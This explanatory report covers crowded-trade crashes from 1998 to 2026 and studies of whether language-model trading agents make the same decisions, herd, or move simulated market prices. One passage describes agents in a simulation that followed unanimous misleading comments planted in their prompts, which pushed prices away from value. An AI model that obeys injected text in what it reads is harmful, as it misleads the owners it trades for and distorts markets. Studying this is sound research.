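In the second week of August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in the United States suddenly lost large amounts of money. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) collected press reports of losses for the month ranging from 5 to 30 percent. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30 percent in a week. Almost all the affected funds chose their shares with computer models and balanced long positions against short ones, so moves in the whole market should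 have had little effect on them. The S&P 500 rose on 7 and 8 August, the first two days of heavy losses.

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they reconstructed the losses with a simple trading rule. Each day, the rule bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and shorted those that had done better, in equal dollar amounts, across about 3,700 US companies. It makes money when price moves reverse and loses when they continue, as they do while a big seller sells off its portfolio. The table shows the rule's simulated returns before trading costs. The long and short positions add up to twice the fund's own money in the second-to-last column and eight times in the last.

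| Date in 2007 | S&P 500 | Trading rule | Trading rule with 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | 2.42% | 0.50% | 2.01% |
| 7 August | 0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| 8 August | 1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| 9 August | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| 10 August | 0.04% | 5.92% | 23.67% |

A fund that followed the rule with 8:1 leverage would have lost more than a quarter of its money in three days. If it had kept its positions through Friday, it would have ended the week down only 1.72 percent. Many real funds cut their positions on Wednesday and Thursday, which added to the selling and caused them to miss part of the rebound.

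Khandani and Lo propose that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had to raise cash quickly, perhaps because of losses on mortgage investments, and sold its shares because they were easiest to sell. Other funds held similar portfolios because they had tested their ideas on the same historical data and found the same patterns, and many used the same commercial software to measure risk. The losses were largest among medium-sized companies, which probably attracted such funds most because the rule earned almost nothing on the largest companies and the smallest were too hard to trade in bulk. The rebound also supports the explanation, because bad news about the companies would have lowered their prices for longer.

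The shrinking edge had made the funds more fragile. The rule's average return fell from 0.57 percent a day in 1998 to 0.13 percent in 2007. To earn in 2007 what 2:1 leverage had earned in 1998, a fund would have needed leverage of almost 9:1. The same pressure exists in the ten-trader example, where competition cuts the net edge from 6.7 basis points to just under one, so a trader would have to hold seven times as much stock per dollar of its own money to earn the old return.

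In a second paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) analysed about 805 million individual trades and concluded that portfolios began to unwind in July. A short burst of selling followed on 1 August between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and a longer one began when the market opened on 6 August. A version of the trading rule that held positions for only five minutes, which imitates a fast market maker, lost money on every trading day from 6 to 13 August. Khandani and Lo suspect that hedge funds that had been acting as market makers were pulling out by 8 August. Unlike official market makers, these funds had no duty to keep trading.

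They also estimated how far a trade of a given size moved prices. By 26 July, they wrote, a $5,000 trade had the same impact as one of about $353,000 on 2 July. That comparison exaggerates the change because it uses a formula in which impact grows with the logarithm of trade size, so a small rise in impact corresponds to a much larger change in size. The estimated impact had risen by 50%, which under the square-root law would make a $5,000 trade equivalent to one of about $11,000.

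Both papers rely on simulated portfolios, and Khandani and Lo call their conclusions tentative. In 2007 they assumed some industry insiders knew exactly what had happened, but a year later they thought even the funds involved might not have seen the wider situation. The funds used statistical models, and shared data and software were enough to give them similar positions. The evidence doesn't show that learning programs caused the losses.

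### Bonds and natural gas

Bond markets had gone through a similar chain of forced sales nine years earlier. Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund that borrowed heavily to bet on price differences between similar bonds. On 17 August 1998, Russia defaulted on its government bonds, and investors around the world moved into the safest assets. The price gap between risky and safe bonds widened, the opposite of what the fund and its imitators had bet on. Lenders issued margin calls, the funds sold bonds that had few buyers, and the gap widened further. Long-Term Capital Management lost $550 million on 21 August alone, and news of its rescue came on 24 September. People and simple models made these trades, with nothing like today's AI.

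The 1998 crisis also helps explain August 2007. Khandani and Lo applied the same trading rule to August 1998, and it made money on 18 of the month's 21 trading days. They suggest that in 1998 fewer firms traded both bonds and shares, less money followed strategies like this one, and funds borrowed less. A backtest of the rule ending in 1998 would therefore have revealed little about the danger nine years later.

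A crowded or oversized position may leave signs before it fails. Amaranth Advisors, a hedge fund that collapsed in September 2006, had allegedly made a very large bet on the difference between the March and April 2007 prices of natural gas. Khandani and Lo measured how well each day's change in that difference predicted the next day's. The relationship became unusually strong in April 2006 and stayed that way until August, which they interpret as a sign that the position had become hard to sell. They chose this single example after the fund had failed, so it doesn't show how often the signal gives false alarms.

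### 6 May 2010

The crash of 6 May 2010 lasted minutes, and investigators could see every trade. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points that afternoon and then recovered most of the loss. The two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint staff report that autumn. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records. Some of the data come from the market for E-mini futures, contracts on the value of the S&P 500 that were then worth about $50,000 each.

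Share prices had been volatile all day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

Fast automated traders bought many of the first contracts. They keep their holdings small, so they soon began selling what they had bought, much of it to one another. According to the regulators, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second stretch but ended it holding only about 200 more than before. This trading added volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, and the selling program sped up because it responded to volume. If long-term investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, a program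 with a 9 percent target sells 900 in the next. If fast traders also pass another 10,000 among themselves, it sells 1,800.

By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and orders to buy had fallen to less than 1 percent of their morning level. The price had dropped by more than 5 percent in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The market then reopened with an auction, and the price began to rise.

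Individual shares kept falling longer because their usual buyers had withdrawn. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. Many of the orders came from ordinary investors who had left instructions to sell if a price fell below a set level. By 3:08 p.m. the E-mini had almost returned to its earlier price.

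Kirilenko and colleagues classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, based on how often they traded and how quickly they returned to small positions. These accounts made up about 29 percent of the day's trading volume. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and other short-term dealers never held more than 1,500, while the program alone was trying to sell 75,000.

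The high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the three days before. They tended to buy in the same second that the price rose and sell in the same second that it fell, and this pattern did not change measurably during the decline. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts as the price dropped further. Their usual trading was therefore enough to add to the selling at the worst moment. The slower dealers changed how they traded, but they kept the contracts they had bought early in the decline until after the pause.

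### What caused the 2010 crash

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, replied that its markets had worked properly and that the 75,000-contract sale was genuine hedging. It added that the seller accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest part of the fall (reproduced on the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010). The program sold the other 40,000 contracts after the pause, while prices were recovering.

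The size of the order alone doesn't explain the crash. An average of about 2.4 million E-mini contracts traded per day over the previous three days, so 35,000 contracts were about 1.5 percent of a normal day's volume. Assuming daily volatility of 2 percent, the square-root law predicts a fall of about a quarter of one percent, and the actual fall was about 20 times larger.

But a small share of all sales can still be a large share of the selling that other traders have to absorb. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, during the fall, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, almost exactly the number the program sold in the same period. If everyone else had behaved the same way without the program, long-term buying and selling would have been close to balanced. The program looks small next to total sales because most of the remaining volume came from traders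 who bought and sold again within minutes.

Others have proposed different causes or contributing factors. The data company Nanex argued that the seller never placed orders that would execute immediately, only orders that waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half of its orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price. They also suggested that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index had broken down. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

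No one has shown that AI played a part. The selling program followed a fixed rule, and the trading records show how the fast traders behaved but not whether any of their software learned from experience.

US government bond prices shot up in a flash event on 15 October 2014. The official inquiry grouped trading accounts by the type of firm that owned them, which can distinguish a bank from a trading company but can't show whether either used AI.

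### Losses in 2025 and 2026

Quantitative share funds had another run of losses in the summer of 2025, but it built up in small daily amounts over several weeks and did not spread to the rest of the industry in a single day. Goldman Sachs, which lends to hedge funds and handles their trades, tracks funds whose managers pick shares themselves, funds that choose shares by computer and funds that run many strategies. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) reports that Goldman's data show no day from the Covid crash to the end of 2025 when all three groups lost more than 0.8 percent.

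All three groups lost more than 0.8 percent on each of 4 February, 28 July and 15 October 2026. The October losses came during a sell-off in companies that make chips, run data centres or supply power for AI. Hedge funds were net sellers of a group of about 100 such shares on all five trading days from 8 to 14 October. Goldman found that most of the selling came from funds closing positions they already held, with few new bets that prices would fall. Funds whose managers pick shares themselves lost 2.9 percent in the week to 15 October. Those focused on Asia lost 6.8 percent in the first half of the month, and South Korea's main share index fell by more than 7 percent on 15 October.

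Later in October, hedge funds had their worst daily losses since the Covid crash, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst daily losses since Covid as tech rout deepens*. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* (2026) reports that they lost more than 3 percent in the week to 20 November. Funds that trade by fixed rules also struggled because sharp price swings triggered further selling, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* (2026).

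As in August 2007, many funds in these episodes owned the same shares and sold them at about the same time. But the 2007 losses mostly reversed within days, while the 2026 funds were still losing money on technology shares more than a month after the selling began. Investors may have lowered their estimates of what AI companies were worth, in which case the lower prices were a correct response and there was no reason to expect a rebound. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026) also lists political shocks and trouble in credit markets among the causes.

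These trades were bets on AI, but the published figures don't show whether AI made any of the trading decisions. People choose the shares in the funds that lost most in mid-October. Some of them probably use language models for research, which could push them towards the same companies, but heavy news coverage of the boom could do that on its own.

### Would AI agents sell or buy?

These cases suggest that a crash doesn't require especially clever or reckless software. Similar positions and automatic rules were enough in 2007, and one simple program in a nervous market was enough to set off the fall in 2010. If an AI agent decides what to sell and leaves the trading to its broker's software, that software could follow a share-of-volume rule like the one from 2010.

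Whether AI agents would join the selling is less clear. In each of the two crashes that reversed, somebody profited by buying. In 2010, traders who moved in and out of positions during the day took most of the contracts that long-term sellers were unloading, probably while selling the matching shares. In 2007, anyone who used Khandani and Lo's trading rule to buy what had fallen and short what had risen would have earned a large return by waiting. The table shows the rule's total return, without extra leverage, on positions based on each day's price moves:

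| Price moves of | After 1 day | After 2 days | After 3 days | After 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | −1.47% | −1.79% | −1.75% | 3.44% |
| 7 August | −2.88% | −4.49% | 1.38% | 4.52% |
| 8 August | −3.99% | 3.79% | 7.81% | 8.20% |
| 9 August | 6.85% | 10.12% | 9.83% | 8.96% |

An agent that recognised on 7 August that the selling was forced would have been right, but it would first have lost 4.49 percent, or about 18 percent with 8:1 leverage. If the leveraged agent had a loss limit of 10 percent, it would have had to sell after one day, adding to the selling pressure it had meant to profit from. Whether it could stabilise the market would have depended more on its borrowing and loss limit than on its judgment.

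Judging the situation correctly is also difficult. Language models have probably been trained on accounts of 2007 and 2010, and could therefore treat sudden, unexplained falls as likely to reverse. Agents that bought AI shares for this reason on the first bad day in October 2026 could have faced weeks of further losses. If many agents bought for the same reason, they could also form a new crowd of buyers who might all have to sell if the price kept falling. Learning by trial and error would help little, since the few years of prices a program trains on may include only one crash or none.

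Capacity limits the danger from any single headline trade. The ten traders' $20.4 million was only about 2 percent of the stock's normal daily volume, and even in the stressed market their exit would have moved the price by less than 1 percent. The funds in 2007 were far larger. At the start of that year, the hedge funds in the database that Khandani and Lo used had over $160 billion in share strategies like these, before borrowing, and each fund held hundreds of positions. AI agents would pose a similar risk if they held many positions in common for weeks, borrowed heavily against them, or followed rising prices without using an estimate of value to decide when to stop.

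To cause a crowded exit, AI agents would also need to make similar decisions about when to sell. The 2007 funds used similar data and software to choose their shares, but their managers and lenders decided separately when to cut positions, which spread the selling over several days. Agents that share a language model might agree on both decisions and sell within seconds of one another. They might also disagree, as identical agents sometimes did in Anand and colleagues' fund simulation, so that some held or bought shares while others sold.

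## Tests of whether language models make the same trading decisions

Researchers have begun to measure how often language models reach the same decision. They ask many models, or many copies of one model, the same questions and compare the answers. Most report the correlation between two agents' errors.

### Why shared errors do not average out

Suppose each program that reads the headline about the contract estimates the share's new value, and each estimate is typically off by 10 cents. If the errors are unrelated, high and low estimates largely cancel out, and the average of a thousand estimates is typically off by only about 0.3 cents. Any error that the programs share stays in the average. If each of N agents has errors with variance σ² (the square of the typical error), and the average correlation between pairs is ρ, then

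variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

The formula comes from adding N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by N². The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second, which *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* describes as a risk floor, does not depend on N. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten estimates is typically off by 7.4 cents and the average of a thousand by 7.1.

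The same formula gives the effective number of agents, meaning how many unrelated agents would produce an equally accurate average:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, so agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as two at most.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found that ten copies of one model counted as about 1.4 independent forecasters. They measured a correlation of 0.70 between the copies, and 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.70) is about 1.4.

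The copies ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and bet against one another in a simulated prediction market, where a bet pays out if the answer it backs is right. On most questions, nearly all the copies were right or nearly all were wrong. Ten copies trading together were right 67.6 percent of the time, and a single copy working alone was right 70.2 percent of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Forty copies did no better. But the questions came from TruthfulQA, a quiz about common misconceptions, not share prices. Models probably agree more on popular myths than on most subjects, which would raise the correlation.

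Part of the similarity came from preference optimization, a late training stage that steers a model towards answers people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared open models from before and after this stage. In one family, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them would count as about 2.2 independent models.

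To see how such correlations could affect a price, suppose a thousand agents each place a $20,000 order in the stock from the square-root example, which trades $1 billion a day, and each is as likely to buy as to sell. The table shows the typical gap between their total buying and selling, and the price move the square-root law predicts from that gap.

| Correlation between agents | Source of the figure | Effective number | Typical net order | Price move |
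|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated agents | 1,000 | $0.6 million | 5 basis points |
| 0.025 | Orders of different fund managers, 2007–2010 | 38 | $3.2 million | 11 basis points |
| 0.40 | Different language models on a quiz | 2.5 | $12.7 million | 23 basis points |
| 0.68 | Copies of one language model on a quiz | 1.5 | $16.5 million | 26 basis points |

The last two rows assume that agents' orders would be as closely related as their quiz errors, which nobody has shown. Even a correlation of 0.025 between each pair of traders, as in the second row, multiplies the typical net order of a thousand traders by five.

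### A panel of seven models

The most direct test of trading decisions is a panel experiment by Ross, So, De Simone, Pozniak and Lo, reported in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* in September 2026. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between price and fair value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They ran each model five times on every scenario and averaged its answers.

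Two models that both buy an underpriced share may agree simply because both are right. Ross and colleagues therefore removed each model's usual reaction to the gap between price and fair value before comparing models. Suppose a share is underpriced by $2. A model that tends to buy ten shares per dollar of underpricing should buy 20, so if it buys 26, the remainder is 6. A more cautious model that tends to buy five shares per dollar should buy 10, so if it buys 13, the remainder is 3. Both bought more than the gap explains, perhaps because the price had been rising. If their remainders rise and fall together across the 64 scenarios, the two models share a habit unrelated to the size of the gap.

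The remainders had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and Ross and colleagues estimated that averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. That implies an average correlation of about 0.48 between models, so a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about two independent models.

More capable models also had more strongly correlated remainders. Ross and colleagues found this pattern across the 21 pairs formed by seven models, whether they measured a pair's average capability by users' votes in head-to-head comparisons or by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Capability and a shared maker together explained 48 percent of the variation in correlation between pairs using votes and 58 percent using MMLU-Pro scores. Having the same maker made no significant difference by itself.

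The 21 pairs are not independent, though, because each of the seven models belongs to six of them. One weak model that behaves oddly produces six pairs with low capability and low correlation, and a standard regression counts them as six separate pieces of evidence. The reported p-values, of 0.001 and below, therefore overstate the certainty. A fairer test would shuffle the capability scores among the models many times and check how often a link as strong arises by chance.

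There is even less evidence about makers. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Leaving out any one model leaves only three pairs with a common maker, which could easily be too few to reveal a real effect. The finding also doesn't conflict with the high correlations in Begin and colleagues' quiz, which compared copies of one model, while Ross and colleagues compared different models from one company.

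Differences in consistency may partly explain why the decisions of more capable models are more correlated. Ren and colleagues note that language-model agents do not reliably repeat a decision on identical inputs. If weaker models are more erratic, their random variation would lower their correlation with every other model, even if they had the same underlying habits. Across many agents in a market, this variation would cancel out and the shared habits would remain, so the combined result would be much the same as if the models were consistent. The 0.48 correlation is based on averages of five answers, and averaging removes some of the variation in single orders, so the correlation between single orders is probably lower.

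The remainders are not purely errors either, because the models all read the same analyst views, and buying more when analysts are optimistic may be sensible. The experiment therefore shows that the models share reactions that the price gap doesn't explain, but not that those reactions are mistaken.

### Quizzes, price forecasts and live calls

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found support for the link between capability and similarity in a much larger sample outside finance, of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, according to the summary in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). On a question with four options, models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors,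 even when different companies had built them.

Other studies use financial questions but measure agreement more loosely. McClellan (2025), in *AI and Financial Fragility*, found that the stock-price predictions of eight language models tend to move together. Accurate predictions would also move together, so the finding doesn't show whether the models share errors or insight. Apte (2026) replayed market events to several copies of a language model and, according to Wang and Saxena, found that shared prompts concentrated the agents' actions. Song, in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, varied the overlap between the documents that trading agents retrieved. The agents could not communicate, so the "herding" in Song's title is the kind that Bikhchandani and Sharma call spurious.

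In a simpler test, Wang and Saxena gave three models, from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, a holding in a stock and then a fake headline. All three sold the whole holding. All three also sold everything when given the fake press release that cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Selling would have been right if the news were true, so their shared error was treating it as true.

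Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded in real time the daily opinions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. In calm markets, when all three models made a call on the same stock, they unanimously recommended buying 97.0 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent models.

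The 0.96 correlation mostly reflects how often the models agreed, because three models that all answer Buy must all be right or all be wrong. The effect on accuracy is easier to interpret. Three independent voters who are each right 60 percent of the time produce a correct majority about 65 percent of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648). The models' actual majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, so asking three models was no more accurate than asking one.

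Zhang did not count Hold as a call, so the unanimity figure also leaves out a common kind of disagreement, in which one model holds while another buys or sells. DeepSeek answered Sell 205 times, more than a quarter of its calls. At least 170 of those must have come when Claude or Gemini made no call on the stock, because the three models split too rarely to account for them.

When the Nasdaq-100 index had fallen over roughly the previous month, 95.6 percent of the three-way calls in Zhang's record were still unanimous Buys. This suggests that these models would be more likely to buy during a sell-off than to join it. But they were only giving opinions, without the borrowed money or loss limits that in August 2007 forced funds to sell positions that would soon have recovered. Almost all the stocks also came from one sector in one year, so the models could have agreed simply because they had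 all learned to favor large technology companies.

### How a better forecast can make a worse price

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, the overall result can be worse even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each used before. Ross and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors.

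The variance formula shows how a shared model could make a market price less accurate even if it improves each trader's forecast. Suppose the price of a share is the average of ten traders' estimates. If each trader uses a separate method that is typically off by 10 cents, the price is typically off by about 3.2 cents. If all ten switch to one model that is typically off by 7 cents, they all make the same error, so the price is also typically off by 7 cents.

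That error gives anyone outside the group an edge. A trader who kept the old method could combine it with the market price, giving the price about twice as much weight, and get an estimate that is typically off by 5.7 cents. Trading on the difference between this estimate and the market price would earn a profit and push the price back towards its proper value. How far the price recovers depends on how many outsiders remain and how much money they have. The profit is available only while most traders rely on the shared model.

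### The Federal Reserve herding experiment

An experiment by two Federal Reserve economists seems to show the opposite. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a well-known study of 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the people with two Claude models, a Meta model, and an Amazon model.

In the experiment, an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Before trading, each participant gets a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70 percent of the time. Participants trade one at a time and can see all earlier trades. In every round, each participant states what they would do with a white signal and with a blue one, which shows whether the signal affects their decision.

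The experiment has two main versions. In the first, the price adjusts fully to every trade, so each participant does best by following their own signal. In the second, the market maker who sets the price thinks there is only a 15 percent chance that the asset's value has changed. The price therefore barely reacts to trades, and copying a run of earlier buyers can be profitable.

| Choice | Professionals, first version | Models, first version | Professionals, second version | Models, second version |
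|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal whichever colour it is | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one colour and stay out on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Make the same trade on either colour | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Stay out on either colour | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Trade against the signal | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only some of the trades in the third row were herding. The rest went against the crowd, including most of the professionals' trades in the first version and all of the models' trades in both versions. The models never followed the crowd, even though copying it would have been the best choice in 37 percent of their decisions in the second version.

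When explaining their choices, the models valued the asset at 70 with a white signal or 30 with a blue one in nearly two thirds of cases, as if nobody had traded before them. One agent with a blue signal bought at 15.52 because it valued the asset at 30. But the price had fallen that low because others had sold on their own signals. Combined with the blue signal, that price implies a value of about 7, so the agent should have sold. The models avoided herding largely by ignoring the information in earlier trades, and they gave up profit as a result.

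Hansen and Lee tested a prompt that told the models when copying was the best choice. With this prompt, the models copied in 47 percent of their decisions in the second version, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. No real trader could write such a prompt, because nobody knows in advance when copying will be profitable. But the result shows that a model's reluctance to herd can depend on its instructions.

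Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded against its signal every time when red meant good news and green meant bad, even though the instructions stated what the colours meant. The more advanced Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. Agents run by different customers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would all have made the same mistake without copying one another.

### Why both sets of results can be true

Hansen and Lee tested whether agents ignore their own information to follow others, but deliberately did not test whether many firms using similar models would act alike. Agents can make the same trade even if they ignore each other's trades. The panel and quiz studies tested whether agents with the same information reach the same conclusion.

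In the second version of the experiment, the models bought on white and sold on blue 97 percent of the time. Each agent's signal was right or wrong independently of the others, which kept the agents from all trading in the same direction.

Suppose a thousand agents trade an underpriced asset worth 100. If each has an independent signal that is right 70 percent of the time, about 700 buy and 300 sell, which leaves 400 net buyers, and the chance that most agents are wrong is negligible. If they all act on one headline that is right 70 percent of the time, the average is still 400 net buyers, but all thousand buy seven times in ten and all thousand wrongly sell the other three.

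Hansen and Lee suggest that agents that act on their own information could make reactions to news more varied and markets more stable. That would follow if the agents had different information. But a thousand programs that read the same headline share the same signal, so a reluctance to herd would not spread out their orders.

### What a test panel leaves out

Panels and quizzes test decisions under controlled conditions. Agents that trade for real owners differ in ways that could lower the correlation, most importantly in their access to private data. A fund's agent might read the fund's own customer surveys or research notes, and other agents would then not share some of its errors. Private data would do less to separate the agents of an app's customers, who mostly rely on the same public news.

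Owners also give their agents different instructions, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as a sceptic or a domain expert, the correlation between them fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. Hansen and Lee gave their models personalities that ranged from a person driven by greed and fear to an automated adviser following fixed rules, and the trading barely changed. One difference is that Begin and colleagues' roles described ways of thinking about a question, so an instruction to be cautious may do less to make agents differ than an instruction to examine different evidence.

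Position limits prevent some agents from acting on a shared decision. If a thousand agents all want to buy, some owners will have no spare cash and others will already hold as much of the stock as they allow. But limits spread orders out only if they differ between agents. In Ross and colleagues' market simulation, every agent started with the same cash and shares, so they reached their limits at similar times, which made their behaviour more alike.

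Owners also choose which companies their agents follow, how often the agents check the news and whether a person must approve each order. Those choices could stagger trades over hours but need not produce more variety of opinion. Zhang also made calls on the same stocks to record a human view, and 830 of the 833 were Buys, a more lopsided record than any of the three models had.

Differences between accounts would have to be very large to remove the problem. If they doubled the variance of each agent's decisions, and none of the extra variation was shared, the correlation between copies of one model would fall from 0.68 to 0.34. Any number of copies would still be equivalent to fewer than three independent agents. To lower the correlation to 0.025, the level between fund managers, the differences would have to raise the variance about 27-fold.

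## Simulated markets filled with language-model agents

In a simulated market, the agents' orders move the price and the agents then react to the new price, whereas in the panels and quizzes no answer changed the price that the next model saw. Researchers can also decide what the asset is really worth, which nobody knows in a real market, and replay the same hour with more agents or an added safeguard. But they have to write the rule that turns orders into prices, and that rule determines much of the result.

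### Early experiments

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) had eight agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o trade one stock through an order book, a list of unmatched offers to buy and sell. Each agent had a role written in plain English, such as speculator or market maker. The stock paid an average dividend of $1.40 a round while cash earned 5 percent, so each share was worth $1.40 ÷ 0.05, or $28. The price rose towards $28 within 15 rounds when trading began at $14, but stayed far above $28 when trading began at $56.

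The choice of roles may explain the difference. Two of the eight agents were optimists who thought prices should be higher, none was a pessimist, and no agent could sell shares it didn't own. Lopez-Lira also found that agents kept to their roles even when it cost them money, so a high price alone would not have made an optimist sell.

*TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 GPT-4o investors with profiles drawn from users of a Chinese investing site. The investors traded ten indexes of large Shanghai shares over five simulated months and could post on a forum. Optimism led to buying, which raised prices and made the investors more optimistic, until prices fell sharply. When the researchers replaced some of the news with negative rumours and sent them to the best-connected investors, the ratio of selling to buying doubled and prices dropped. A run with 1,000 agents produced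 an index that moved much like the real one in 2023. Those prices were public before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the model may have memorised some of them.

Later work found that results depend heavily on the choice of model. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) repeated a classic laboratory experiment in which people often bid an asset far above its known value. Language models traded more alike than people did, and large bubbles did not reliably appear. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) did find bubbles on average across models, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced severe ones while the newer Llama 3.3 70B priced the asset almost exactly at its value. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), news text changed which AI companies' models chose to trade. That market provides little evidence about prices, because large standing orders near $100 absorbed most of the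 trading.

### Accurate and misleading information

The simulation in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* varies how much of the market language-model agents make up. It has one asset and lasts 100 rounds. The asset's true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 in round 33 and drops to $90 in round 66. Some of the traders are agents that all run on one model, and the rest are noise traders. Each agent sees recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. After every round, the price moves according to a simple rule:

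price change = δ × (shares bought − shares sold) ÷ number of traders

Here δ sets how strongly orders move the price. Ross and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, with five runs per setting. For all three models, the average gap between price and true value shrank steadily as agents replaced noise traders. That gap is roughly the edge left for anyone who knows the true value, so the edge shrank too.

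| Model, when every trader is an agent | Shares traded per dollar of mispricing | Average gap between price and value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

The models that traded more aggressively kept the price closer to value, as the price rule implies. If every agent trades λ shares per dollar of mispricing, each round closes a fraction δ × λ of the gap between price and value. With δ at 0.2, for example, Gemini's agents would close 30 percent of the gap each round and leave $3.30 of a $20 gap after five rounds, while Sonnet's would close 23 percent and leave $5.40. Sonnet corrected the price most slowly, although it has the highest scores of the three on general tests of ability and Gemini has the lowest.

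Because the rule divides by the number of traders, ten times as many traders in the same proportions would not move the price any faster. The simulation therefore shows the effect of the agents' share of the market, but not of their number. In a market of fixed depth, each extra agent would increase the fraction of the gap closed each round. With enough agents, their combined orders would more than close the gap and the price would overshoot, as it did when ten traders each sized their orders as if trading alone.

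In another experiment, every agent also read eight comments about the market each round, with three runs per setting. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, the agents always traded towards the true value. In the other version, all eight comments claimed that the value estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high and told agents to use a lower figure. An agent that believed them would value a $120 share at $92 to $96 and sell it at $100.

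With the misleading comments, only 68 percent of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, 54 percent from Haiku agents and 42 percent from Sonnet agents pushed the price towards its true value. When all the traders were agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Adding agents increased the error because they all read the same comments and made the same mistake.

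Both results come from nearly extreme conditions. The accurate version gave agents an almost correct value, which a real trader has to work out, so it probably overstates how much agents would improve prices. The misleading version gave them eight unanimous comments in every round and told them to follow the comments, so it partly measures whether the models obey text in their prompts. Ross and colleagues did not test a mixture of true and false comments, so the results don't show how much disagreement is enough to protect the price.

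### One false headline

Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which the number of agents does matter. The agents copy the three models that sold on fake news in the earlier test. After a false headline about an accounting investigation, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. The models differed more when the price fell without news. Luna never sold. DeepSeek sold in 89 percent of cases after a 6 percent fall if its holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold when it was losing money.

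The simulated agents then bought and sold at the measured frequencies. As a check on this shortcut, Luna made each agent's decision live for the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, as it had with the measured frequencies.

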